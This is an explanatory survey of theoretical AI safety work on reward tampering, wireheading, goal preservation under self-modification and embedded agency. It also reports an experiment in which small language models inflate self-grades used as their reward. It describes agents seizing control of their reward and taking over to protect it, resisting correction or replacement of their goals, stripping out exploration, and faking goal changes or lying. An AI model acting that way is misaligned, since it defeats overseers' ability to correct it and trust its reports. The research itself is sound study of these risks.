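If the agent loses only one step when an attempt fails, almost any chance of success is worth taking over a long enough horizon. But if failure means shutdown, the attempt is worthwhile only when the probability of success, p, exceeds 0.8, however long the horizon. An agent that expects its overseers to react therefore has a reason to hold back until it is likely to succeed.

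### The argument of Cohen, Hutter and Osborne

Ring and Orseau simply gave their agents a delusion box. In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that a sufficiently advanced agent would find an equivalent in the ordinary world. Cohen explained the argument in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

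It starts with a magic box whose screen shows, as a number from 0 to 1, how good the world is. A camera reads the number and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward. This removes the problem of measuring what people want, but two hypotheses still fit everything the agent has seen. On the distal model, the reward is the number on the screen. On the proximal model, it is the number that the camera sees. Cohen then makes six assumptions:

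1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would. An agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another could not do well otherwise.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it values information that will improve its later choices.
3. It does not begin with an overwhelming bias towards the distal model.
4. It can test the models cheaply, for instance by putting a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera.
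5. If it has a rich enough set of actions, some plan would probably let it take over the world.
6. It will probably beat weaker opponents in any contest that it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions lead to the experiment with the paper. The reward follows the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model, and from then on the agent maximises what the camera sees. If it left a sheet marked "1" in place, people would remove the sheet or switch the agent off, and preventing this requires power over people. Even with that power, the agent could always use more resources to reduce the risk of losing its reward, for example from one in a million to one in ten million by building defences against comets. People need some of the same energy to grow food, and the last two assumptions imply that they would lose the contest for it. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude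 that humans would probably not survive if such an agent were deployed.

The amount of bias the third assumption has to exclude depends on the agent's horizon. Suppose, with the earlier rewards, that the agent gives up one step's reward to run a test, that it gives the proximal model a probability of 0.1, and that a positive result lets it raise its reward from 0.8 to 1 per step. Testing then increases its expected total reward if its horizon is longer than 41 steps. If the probability is one in a billion, the horizon has to be longer than about four billion steps. A bias that protects an agent with a short horizon may therefore fail to protect one with a long horizon.

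Cohen accepts that the assumptions can fail, and in much of his work he tries to make them fail. A chess program would violate the third, because "winning brings reward" is far simpler than a hypothesis that includes the Earth and the computer running the game. An agent that cares only about its next few rewards would expect to lose more reward by experimenting than it would gain. An agent may have no way to take over anything if it is sealed in a room with its operator and cares only about rewards it receives before the door opens. Cohen has also worked on a pessimistic agent that judges each plan by the worst result that any plausible hypothesis predicts, which makes it avoid radically new plans.

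One of the interviewers suggested the simpler defence of showing the agent the paper trick during training and marking those rewards as wrong. Cohen replied that the proximal model can fit these examples by adding an exception, so that the reward is whatever the camera sees unless somebody has pressed the "wrong" button. The exception makes the model a little more complex, and Cohen would like research on whether enough such complications could rule the model out in practice.

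### Whether training produces an agent that pursues reward

All six assumptions concern an agent that maximises reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, doubts that training usually produces one. In reinforcement learning, a reward changes the system so that it is more likely to act similarly in similar situations. If a robot is rewarded whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the computations that recognise rubbish and pick it up. If a robot that cares about tidiness later discovers a button that produces the rewards, it has a reason not to press it, because doing so would train it to press buttons. Turner agrees that AIXI would seize control of its reward signal, but knows of no real training method that leads to AIXI in the limit.

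Turner argues that training selects for pursuing anything that always accompanies reward just as strongly as for pursuing reward itself. This is a reply to the objection that training selects whatever gets the most reward. If a robot is rewarded exactly when it reaches a red goal, then pursuing reward, the goal or red things would work equally well. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet most people don't make that their aim.

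In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen answers by returning to the agent that faces a series of new video games. The agent has to learn during play what counts as success, so it must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about its goal. It can then interfere with that observation. Cohen also thinks evolution is a poor comparison because it is slow and learns only from real lives. A training algorithm with a model of the world could prepare a system for sperm banks before any existed.

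This shows that some agents need evidence about their goals, but it leaves open whether they would care about the evidence or about what it represents. Someone who uses a thermometer to keep a room warm doesn't usually heat the thermometer instead of the room. Cohen would describe such a person as having a huge bias towards the distal model, and he grants that "it believes reward comes from winning at chess" and "it just wants to win at chess" amount to the same thing. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the third assumption, which depends on what training does to real systems and can't be settled by definition.

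The type of system matters too. Turner later added that the essay was about model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without planning in a model of the world. A comment in *when is reward ever the optimization target* objects that the claim therefore doesn't cover people, who make important decisions by planning with models, or any other capable agent, which would do the same. But planning doesn't guarantee the pursuit of reward. As *Reward Function Design* explains, a planner generally judges its plans by a learned estimate of their value. That estimate can differ from the true reward in unfamiliar situations, such as a first opportunity to tamper. Steve Byrnes likewise argues in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* that even a system with built-in planning may want something other than its reward.

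### An experiment with language models

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested what happens when a model's grade for its own work serves as its reward. They trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. Each run had 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples, under one of three conditions:

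- **Control:** the model answers, and an external score of the answer is its reward.
- **Honest:** the model also grades itself, but the reward is still the external score.
- **Selfgrade:** the model's own grade is the reward.

The clearest effect came from Llama on summaries. Under Selfgrade, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. Under Control, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, it was about 0.55 under Honest and 0.92 under Selfgrade. More than half of the inflation under Selfgrade was therefore overconfidence that appeared without any incentive, and making the grade count added about 0.37. Inflation under Selfgrade was only about 0.20 for film reviews. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got 75 per cent of the answers right.

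Africa and Ting had predicted inflation from a short proof. If some action always yields an observed reward of 1, and honest work yields at most r < 1, then tampering is better by at least 1 − r for every discount factor. A model that grades its own work has such an action, because it can write "1" as easily as any other number. The horizon doesn't matter because tampering sacrifices no reward here, unlike in the ten-step example.

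This is good evidence that training will exploit a model's access to its own reward, at least in small models, but much weaker evidence that the models were pursuing reward. Africa and Ting used REINFORCE, one of the algorithms that Turner's essay covers, which strengthens the tendency to give high grades whether or not the model has any aim. Turner's test for pursuing reward is whether a system reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. The Selfgrade models never faced that choice, because they could give both a good answer and a high grade, as Mistral often did in arithmetic.

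Language models also differ from the rubbish-collecting robot in a way that weakens Turner's case. The robot learns about the button after training has given it other aims, but a language model has read about rewards before reinforcement learning starts, so training could strengthen reward-seeking thoughts from the beginning. Turner said in 2022 that he had not yet analysed this kind of training. Africa and Ting add that separating grades from reward may not be enough for a model that understands its situation, since it might inflate its grades to influence whether people deploy it.

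### Utility defined on a model of the world

Hibbard's solution is to calculate utility from the agent's model of its environment, which the agent first infers from its actions and observations. He illustrates this with his dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and is satisfied that they are reasonably happy. Because he cares about the dogs, he avoids delusions about them.

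Hibbard works through a small example with three switches, s, r and v. The agent sees s and v, and gets utility by guessing r, which it can't see. At each step r takes the previous value of s, so an agent that keeps watching s always knows r. s follows a fixed rule 99 per cent of the time and takes the opposite value otherwise. The agent can overwrite its observations, but then it has to predict s from the rule. Its next guess is right with probability 0.99, and that probability drifts towards 0.5 as errors accumulate. Overwriting its observations would therefore lower its expected utility, so the agent doesn't do it.

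The designer must describe the target before the agent has learned its model, and well enough that the agent can later find the target in that model. The description "the switch that you cannot see" fails in a world with two unseen switches. The model also has to be accurate. Hibbard accepts this in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, but argues that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than wireheading, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. He supports the method with examples instead of a proof for a broad class of agents.

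### Reward as evidence

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes an agent meant to work without its designer writing down the utility function. The agent treats reward as evidence about an unknown true utility function, which it tries to maximise. This doesn't prevent tampering by itself, because an agent can also tamper with evidence.

Suppose a chess-playing agent gives probability 2/3 to a utility function on which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to one on which losing is worth 1. A neutral position is worth 0 on both. The agent can lose on purpose and set its sensor to report 1. A reward of 1 for a lost game is consistent only with the second function, so the agent becomes certain that losing is good and values its plan at 1. Everitt and Hutter prove that such an agent always values an action at its expected reward, so it is no safer than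 an ordinary reward-seeking agent.

They therefore restrict its actions. The agent has two ways to predict the reward in a given state. One uses everything it knows about the world, including the condition of its sensors, and the other uses only its beliefs about the utility function. It may take an action only if the two predictions agree in every state that could result. If the sensor is rigged to report 1, the first method predicts a reward of 1 for a lost game with certainty, while the second gives that reward a probability of 1/3, so rigging the sensor is forbidden. The agent can no longer gain by shifting its own beliefs through the actions that remain. Losing is then worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, which is worse than the neutral position.

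In a toy simulation with 20 states and 10 possible utility functions, the ordinary agent always chose a false reward of 3, the maximum. The restricted agent avoided it, and under most settings its rule allowed only states where the sensor was undisturbed.

The designer doesn't have to list the forbidden forms of tampering, but the proof needs several assumptions. The two predictions must agree whenever the sensor is working properly, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to guarantee this in general. At least one action must pass the test. The proof also assumes that tampering is deliberate, because the rule can allow some tampering. For example, a sensor stuck at 0 passes in the neutral position because both methods predict 0 there. The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, so it does not cover an agent that tampers now to gain reward later.

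### Tracing the causes of reward

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues approached the problem with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows connect the agent's decisions, the things those decisions affect, and the reward. An agent has an instrumental goal to bring something about if it can do so and doing so would raise its reward. Influencing X can therefore be an instrumental goal only if a chain of arrows leads from a decision through X to the reward, however capable the agent is. The influence that a chain represents may still be zero, so, as Everitt and colleagues stress, a diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but cannot establish one.

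In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter use the running example of an agent that earns 1 for each diamond in a goal area and loses 1 for each rock. If the agent can edit its reward function, its actions can affect later rewards through that function, and it might edit the function so that rocks count as diamonds. They propose to break this causal path with current-RF (reward function) optimisation, in which the agent judges every future by the function it has now. Three rocks in the goal area are then worth −3, whatever value an edited function would give them, so the agent gains nothing from the edit.

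This leaves the inputs exposed, because an intact reward function will still reward a forged picture of diamonds. Protecting the inputs takes a separate design principle, and Everitt and colleagues credit Hibbard with an early way of doing so. They conclude that the principles together can remove the incentive for both forms of tampering. This conclusion assumes that the diagram includes every route by which the agent can affect its reward, and that the agent maximises the objective its designers gave it. Turner expects training to produce a system with a different objective, a possibility Everitt and colleagues set aside.

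Current-RF optimisation can also make an agent resist correction. If the designers want to replace a mistaken reward function, the agent will judge the replacement by the old function, and a future in which it pursues something else will usually score lower.

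## When the agent can rewrite its own policy or goals

An agent that judges every future by its present reward function will usually resist having that function replaced, and will usually choose not to replace it itself. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goal, because it is more likely to reach the goal if its future self still works towards it. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) restates the argument with an agent that wants paperclips and considers wanting thumbtacks instead. Because the agent still wants paperclips when it compares the two goals, it judges them by the number of paperclips each would lead to, and will probably keep the old one.

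Omohundro allowed some exceptions. An agent might care about the form of its own utility function, or storing the function might take a lot of its resources. Miller and colleagues mention an agent that wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. Once it has a proof, it could delete the irrelevant half to save memory. An agent might also gain from letting others see that its goals have changed.

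The argument assumes that the agent foresees how its altered self would behave and judges that behaviour by its current goal. Everitt and colleagues (2016) examined what happens when either assumption fails.

### A model in which actions change the agent

Each action in the model has two parts because it also selects the next policy, as in "drive to the bridge, and from tomorrow run program 12". The second part picks the policy by name, and some policies cannot have names. If an action could pick any policy, there would be at least as many actions as policies, but there are always more policies than actions.

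In another version of the model, the second part of the action selects the next utility function, and the agent follows the policy that is best under that function. This allows nearly the same changes as selecting the policy directly, because every policy is best for some utility function, such as one that returns 1 if the latest action agrees with the policy and 0 if it doesn't.

Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification here. A courier who stops trying a bridge after finding it shut five times has followed one policy throughout, because a policy specifies what to do after every possible history.

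Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent can make any change to its policy or goals at any time and knows what each change does. They also assume that the utility function neither rewards nor punishes changes as such, and that the environment responds only to the first part of an action, not the part that rewrites the agent. Rewriting a goal can therefore affect the world only through what the agent does afterwards.

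In one example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and maximises a reward for legal moves and wins. It discovers that, because of a bug, the interface also accepts a command that replaces the agent's utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether the agent uses the command depends on how it calculates the value of doing so.

### Three ways to value a change

Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent. All three add up discounted utility over future steps, but they differ in which utility function they apply to those steps and which policy they expect to follow.

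| Agent | Utility function applied to later steps | Policy expected to choose later actions | Theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Either | Switching to a function that always returns 1 is optimal |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | Changing itself makes no difference to the value it calculates |
| Realistic | The present one | The one it will have by then | Its later policies still act optimally by the original function |

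Suppose an agent earns 0.5 per step by making paperclips and has a discount factor of 0.9. Continuing to make paperclips is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. The agent can also switch to a utility function that returns 1 whatever happens. A hedonistic agent scores the later steps by the new function, so it values switching at 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and switches. Utility in the model never exceeds 1 per step, so no plan can be worth more than 10.

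A realistic agent judges the same switch by how many paperclips would result. Its successor would be fully satisfied whatever it did, so it would have no reason to make any. If production stops at once, the switch is worth 0, and the agent declines it. Suppose instead that the agent still makes paperclips during the step in which it switches, and its successor happens to make them in a fraction q of later steps. The switch is then worth 0.5 + 4.5q, which is less than the 5 the agent gets by not switching, unless q = 1.

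An ignorant agent also counts paperclips, but it expects its present policy to keep choosing its actions whatever it writes into its own program. It therefore values "make paperclips and switch" and "make paperclips and don't switch" equally, at 5. It may do either, depending on how it breaks ties, and could wreck itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues expect this mistake from agents whose designers assumed that actions can never affect the agent itself, as Hutter did with AIXI.

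The theorem about realistic agents is proved by induction. Suppose the current policy is optimal by the original utility function, and one possible successor would act suboptimally after some percept. The agent gives every percept a nonzero probability, so this successor has a strictly lower expected value than one that would act optimally after every percept. An agent following an optimal policy won't choose it, so the next policy is optimal too. The same reasoning applies to each policy after that.

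Everitt and colleagues measure performance by the same expected utility that realistic agents maximise, so they concede that the good performance of these agents is nearly a tautology. Their theorem also shows that realistic agents perform well however they break ties between actions with equal expected utility. Hibbard had earlier proved only that some optimal policy never modifies itself, which is also true for ignorant agents. A realistic agent may still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its program to run faster.

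The theorem doesn't cover changes to the agent's inputs. A realistic chess player might keep its utility function but alter the chessboard program to report wins, much as a reward-seeking agent would use a delusion box. Besides resisting correction, a realistic agent may undo features that its designers want. If they intend its utility function to change as it learns what people want, the agent will prefer to stop learning, because it judges the future by its current function. It may also remove any random exploration they add, because exploring usually lowers expected utility.

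### Proof and trust in a successor

In this model the agent already has an expected value for every possible successor. The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2007, can rewrite any part of its own source code, but it must first prove that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. The proof must show that rewriting now is better than continuing to search for other rewrites, so the machine won't accept a small improvement if waiting has a higher expected utility. It also passes over every improvement whose benefit it can't prove.

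One improvement that is hard to prove is a successor that also acts on proofs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this case in 2013. They called their agents tiling agents, because each approves a successor much like itself, which approves another, in a repeating pattern. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove in a formal system T that the action is safe, and it considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same T. The successor will face choices that the agent can't list in advance. The agent does know that the successor will take an action b only if T proves that b is safe. To conclude that b really will be safe, it needs to prove in T that

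if T proves φ, then φ,

where φ is the statement "b is safe".

Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, makes this principle almost useless. If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", the theorem states, then T already proves φ. The proof takes four steps:

1. T can express a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ".
2. If T proves L, it also proves that it proves L, and from these two facts it proves φ. T can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves φ".
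3. By assumption, T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Combining this with step 2 gives "if T proves L, then φ", which is L.
4. So T proves L. It therefore also proves that it proves L, and hence it proves φ.

If φ is "0 = 1", the principle amounts to the claim that T is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent T can't prove this.

The agent can therefore approve the successor by this route only if it has already proved that each of the successor's possible actions is safe, and then it gains little by delegating. It could instead build a successor that relies on a weaker system that T can prove sound, but that successor would need a still weaker system for its own successor. With a chain of 100 systems, each able to prove the next one sound, the agents could delegate at most 99 times.

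Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle but regarded the underlying puzzle as only partly solved. They left open how a self-modifying agent that reasons with probabilities should decide. The obstacle makes an agent mistakenly reject a successor that shares its goal and reasons equally well, so it doesn't threaten the goal itself. It affects only agents that insist on proof. People hand work to colleagues they merely believe to be reliable, and an agent could do the same if it accepted some risk of error.

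### Errors that grow through self-modification

How much such errors matter depends on their kind. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) modifies the model of Everitt and colleagues by making the agent slightly imperfect. This agent, an ε-optimiser, chooses actions whose expected value is at most ε below the best available. If the agent can't modify itself, this limit holds in every situation it meets. But a self-modifying agent also chooses its successor, and a successor that will do great damage much later may lower today's expected value by less than ε.

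A loss of δ that begins at step t counts for only γ^(t−1) × δ at the first step. The agent tolerates a loss of ε at the first step, so δ can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1). The loss also can't exceed the highest achievable value, which gives the bound

min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

With γ = 0.9, the highest achievable value is 10. If ε is 0.01, the possible loss grows to about 0.1 by step 23 and 1 by step 45, and it reaches the full 10 by step 67. Heavier discounting makes the possible loss grow faster. With γ = 0.5, the highest value is 2, and the agent could lose all of it by step 9.

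By contrast, an agent that optimises perfectly but has imperfect knowledge loses only a bounded amount, however long it runs. If γ is 0.9 and the utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 per step, the agent loses at most 0.2 out of 10. If instead its probabilities for the next percept are off by up to 0.01, it loses at most about 1.7. A discount factor that is too low also causes a loss that doesn't grow with time. The agent judges every successor by the same nearly correct standard, so it never chooses one that would do worse by that standard.

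Setting ε to zero gives back the theorem about realistic agents, in which a perfect optimiser never drifts. But an agent with any error, however small, may eventually lose everything, so the theorem is a poor guide to real systems, none of which optimises perfectly.

The bound describes the worst case, though, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent would decline this far. That would take a series of choices in which nearly all of the permitted error causes distant harm, whereas errors in random directions might do much less harm. Their model also has no operators who could notice the decline and correct it. By the agent's own discounted measure, the total loss never exceeds ε. The decline matters if people care about the distant future more than the agent does, for instance because its designers introduced discounting only to make the calculations manageable.

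### Changing goals to influence others

A perfect optimiser may also have good reason to change its goal. Miller and colleagues give three conditions that cover most such cases. The agent must expect the change to produce a better result as measured by its old utility function, it must care how other agents treat it, and those agents must be able to observe at least part of its utility function.

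In one game, Alice can play Nice or Mean, and the agent promises her a reward for playing Nice. Suppose the agent gets 10 paperclips if she plays Nice and none if she plays Mean, and giving the reward uses up 3. Once Alice has played Nice, the agent does better by keeping the reward. She foresees this and plays Mean, so the agent gets nothing. If the agent visibly rewrites its utility function to include a large penalty for breaking promises, Alice will trust it and play Nice, and it ends up with 7 paperclips.

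*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), which concerns goals that let designers update them, gives a formal test for whether a goal encourages its own replacement. The test caps the value of changing the goal at the value of keeping it, both measured by the original goal, and checks whether the best actions remain the same. In the game with Alice, the cap lowers the value of changing from 7 to 0, so keeping the goal becomes just as good. This changes the set of best actions, so the original goal did encourage its own replacement. For the realistic agent that could switch to a constant utility of 1, the cap makes no difference because switching was already worth less than carrying on.

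An agent can also sometimes benefit from becoming able to lie. Miller and colleagues describe a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves a strong castle alone, destroys a weak one, and raids the fields if unsure. A defender who can't lie will announce that the castle is strong whenever it is, so the attacker can infer from silence that it is weak. If the defender loses 10 when the castle is destroyed and 2 when the fields are raided, a defender who can't lie loses 5 on average, while one known to be capable of lying always loses 2.

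Some changes to an agent's goals would look perverse to anyone who didn't know the original goal. A paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies could make itself hate green paperclips. The enemies would then make green paperclips to hurt it, which would serve its original goal.

A series of such changes can ruin the original goal even if the agent approves each one. Suppose a paperclip maximiser allies itself with a thumbtack maximiser, and both agree to value the two products equally. They then meet a stronger agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They agree because, by their current utility function, the extra thumbtacks make up for the loss of every paperclip. The paperclip maximiser could have prevented this by including, in its first change, a heavy penalty for any later change that would be worse by its original goal. But its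 ally would then have trusted it less, because it might later drop its concern for thumbtacks.

Miller and colleagues present their cases as counterexamples to a strong form of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The cases don't contradict the theorem about realistic agents, because that theorem assumes that the environment doesn't respond to changes inside the agent. In these cases, others can see the agent's goals and respond to them, so changing the goals scores higher under the realistic value function than keeping them. The agent still uses its original goal to make this choice, though it may not keep that goal afterwards.

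How often this would happen depends on how much competition the agent faces. An agent that quickly became far more powerful than all others would not need their trust. If many equally advanced agents were barely surviving and couldn't agree to limit their rivalry, Miller and colleagues expect that nearly everything in their original goals would be replaced by whatever best influences other agents. Even then, an agent would prefer to fake a change in its goals, so its partners would demand evidence that is hard to forge.

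### Whether rationality requires keeping a goal

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, object to the premise that Omohundro's argument shares with its critics. They distinguish means-rationality, taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing one's ends for good reasons. Omohundro's argument appeals only to means-rationality, which they argue an agent violates only if it fails to take a required means to a goal it has. While the agent still has its goal, it hasn't yet failed to achieve it, and once it has given the goal up, it can't fail to pursue a goal it no longer has. They conclude that an agent is at no point means-irrational for abandoning its goal.

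Southan defended this in the LessWrong forum discussion *a timing problem for instrumental convergence*. One critic there adapted an example from the article. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She knows this and doesn't press it. The critic holds that she is irrational at the moment she decides not to press it, because she wants the wall to be blue and is refusing to do something necessary for that.

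Southan and colleagues anticipated this reply. They accept that it is normally irrational for an agent to ensure now that it will later lack the means to its goal. They make an exception when the means it will lack is the goal itself, because the agent will no longer have the goal when the failure occurs. The critic answers that the irrationality lies in refusing the necessary means, regardless of when the failure occurs.

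The critic has the stronger argument if Marian's goal is simply that the wall should be blue. Throwing away her only brush on the first day would be irrational on that day, even though it would not affect the wall until the second. Her goal concerns the wall, so it shouldn't matter whether she defeats it by discarding the brush or the desire. The exception is more plausible if she wants the wall to be blue for as long as she cares about it. People have some goals of this kind, such as finishing a novel they are enjoying.

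Other participants describe the dispute using utility functions. The realistic agent scores all future steps by its present function, so it will protect that function. The hedonistic agent scores each step by the function it will have then, so it will want an easier goal. Southan accepts neither description and says only that "goal abandonment does not dissatisfy anything". For example, someone who drops the goal of eating any cake she is offered does not fail at that goal by later declining cake.

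This suggests that an agent could also score the future by its present goal but count only the steps at which it still has that goal. Whether it keeps the goal then depends on whether it counts successes or failures. The paperclip maker scores 5 if it keeps its goal and nothing after dropping it, so it keeps it. An agent that counts failures, and expects a few even if it tries its best, would score better by dropping its goal at once. AIXI behaves similarly when its rewards are negative and it treats the end of the interaction as worth zero. Southan denies that the argument is about any particular utility function or that it predicts what an agent will do.

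Southan also agrees that preserving a goal usually helps to achieve it, and rejects only the claim that abandoning one is irrational. This is compatible with a weaker claim about tendencies, such as Gallow's finding, in *Instrumental Divergence*, that rational choice favours preserving desires even when the desires are random. It is also compatible with agents preserving their goals for reasons unrelated to rationality. One participant expects developers to build systems that protect their own present values, because people roughly do this, current AI systems seem to as well, and nobody has a good plan for making very useful systems that don't. Southan found this plausible, but pointed out that it assumes a superintelligence will resemble minds we already know, whereas Omohundro's argument was supposed to hold for minds of any kind.

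## When the agent is part of the world it predicts

An agent that can rewrite its own program may still be separate from its environment, if nothing else in the world can access that program. In AIXI's formula the separation is complete, because none of its hypotheses includes the machine that computes its actions. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call such agents dualistic in *Embedded Agency*. An embedded agent is smaller than its environment, is made of the same material, and has no fixed channel for sending actions and receiving percepts.

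A dualistic agent misjudges damage to itself. AIXI can learn that an action leads to zero reward forever, but it can't represent something in the world changing how it chooses. If AIXI controlled a courier robot that could open the drawer holding its own processor, cutting a wire there might ruin its planning, yet it would evaluate the cut as if it could still pick the best action afterwards. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, warn that an agent may take large risks if it doesn't recognise that outside forces could alter its computer or memory.

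### Playing against an exact copy

The world may also contain copies of the agent. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself and has proof that its opponent is a copy. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0.

A dualistic agent treats the twin's move as unaffected by its own. If the twin cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 3p and defecting is worth 4p + (1 − p) = 3p + 1. Defecting is better by 1 whatever p is, so both copies defect and get 1 each.

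But two copies in the same situation will make the same choice. If the agent takes its own choice as evidence about its twin's, and the choices match with probability q, cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth q + 4(1 − q) = 4 − 3q. Cooperating is better when q is above 2/3. For an exact copy, q is 1, so cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 1.

Philosophers disagree about which calculation is right. Under causal decision theory, an agent judges an action by what it causes, and so defects. Under evidential decision theory, an agent judges an action by how good it would be to learn that it had taken that action, and so cooperates. A defector can argue that defecting earns 1 more whatever the twin does. A cooperator can reply that this comparison relies on the copies choosing differently, which never happens. Demski and Garrabrant connect the dispute to what the agent counts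 as itself, since an agent that identifies with both copies will think it controls both moves.

An agent that treats its own action as evidence runs into trouble if it knows its own program. It can work out what it will do, so every other action has probability 0, and the expected result of such an action is 0/0, which is undefined. Reasoning by proof instead of probability can be worse. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either $5 or $10. It takes the $5 if it finds a proof that doing so yields more, and otherwise takes the $10. If it searches long enough, it always takes the $5. Suppose it proved the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". It would then take the $5, which would make the statement true, because in logic anything follows from the false claim that it takes the $10. The agent can prove that a proof of the statement would make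 it true, so by Löb's theorem it can prove the statement itself.

### Why AIXI is missing from its own hypotheses

AIXI considers only environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. No program can approximate AIXI's own behaviour this way, so its hypotheses do not include an environment that contains another AIXI. Its predictions are still worse than those of any computable predictor by at most a bounded amount, but they need not converge on the truth. Demski and Garrabrant note that the beliefs of an agent in this position can oscillate forever.

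Adding the missing agents to the list of hypotheses is difficult. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates why with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player believes the other will cooperate until some fixed round or until someone defects, and then always defect. The best reply to such beliefs is another policy of the same kind, so each player's beliefs can include the other's true policy. If the players also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best reply is no longer among the policies they consider. Adding that reply changes their beliefs, and the new best reply may also be missing.

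### Joint AIXI

The most direct way to embed AIXI is to let it predict its own actions. Researchers usually assumed this would fail, but Wyeth and Hutter found no solid proof, so they analysed the design in 2025 and named it joint AIXI. It applies the universal prior to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, as if a single program printed both. When it considers an action, it gives more weight to the programs that predicted that action, so it reasons evidentially.

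Wyeth and Hutter tested joint AIXI in the simplest environment they could define, where the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same number as its reward. They proved that for some infinite sequences of actions, joint AIXI never learns this rule. The probability it gives to the correct percept repeatedly falls below some fixed level less than 1, and the probability it gives to the whole sequence of correct percepts shrinks to zero. Ordinary AIXI keeps the probability of the whole sequence above a fixed positive number, because "the percept copies the action" is one of its hypotheses. Joint AIXI's programs must also predict the actions. A program that chooses actions by coin toss and copies them as percepts predicts every percept perfectly, but it can lose weight to programs that predict the actions better and the percepts worse.

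The theorem doesn't show that joint AIXI would behave badly, because the proof lets an adversary choose the actions. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never produce a harmful sequence. Every harmful sequence is uncomputable, but so is joint AIXI's policy, so uncomputability alone doesn't rule out harmful behavior. How joint AIXI behaves under its own policy is an open question.

The failure disappears if joint AIXI rescales its predictions to make up for the probability that programs leave unassigned when they might stop printing. If the correct percept has probability 0.6, the wrong one 0.001, and 0.399 is unassigned, rescaling raises the correct percept's probability to 0.6/0.601, or about 0.998. Wyeth and Hutter prove that with this change the probability of the correct percept approaches 1 in every deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions. So in the copying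 environment, the unscaled version keeps expecting that the sequence might end, rather than coming to expect the wrong percept. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the positive result extends to environments that involve chance, but nobody has settled this.

### Reflective oracles

Joint AIXI's actions come from a process outside its hypotheses, so the analysis has to allow for an adversary. Reflective oracles remove this mismatch. A program queries the oracle with another program, an input and a number p. The oracle returns 1 if the other program would output 1 on that input with probability above p, and 0 if the probability is below p. The other program may also query the same oracle.

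This allows a version of the liar paradox. A program could ask the oracle whether the program itself is more likely to output 1 than 0, and then output the opposite of the answer. Any fixed answer would be wrong. But the oracle may answer at random when the probability of outputting 1 is exactly p, which is 1/2 here. If the oracle returns 1 half the time, the program also outputs 1 half the time, and there is no contradiction.

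If AIXI's hypotheses are programs with access to this oracle, they can describe AIXI itself, and AIXI can learn to predict other agents like it. AIXI also becomes easier to compute. Leike and colleagues construct a limit-computable oracle by searching through partial oracles, each covering more questions more precisely than the last, and backtracking whenever one proves inconsistent.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) prove in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that Bayesian players of this kind come close to a Nash equilibrium if they know which game they are repeating. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing policy alone. Players who have to learn the game may not come close to one. Leike and colleagues give an example using matching pennies, where the first player wins if two coins match and the second wins if they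 differ. Both players have dogmatic priors, which lead the first to repeat heads, heads, tails for ever and the second always to play heads. The second player wins a third of the rounds and never discovers that tails would win two thirds. Players who explore by Thompson sampling do converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium.

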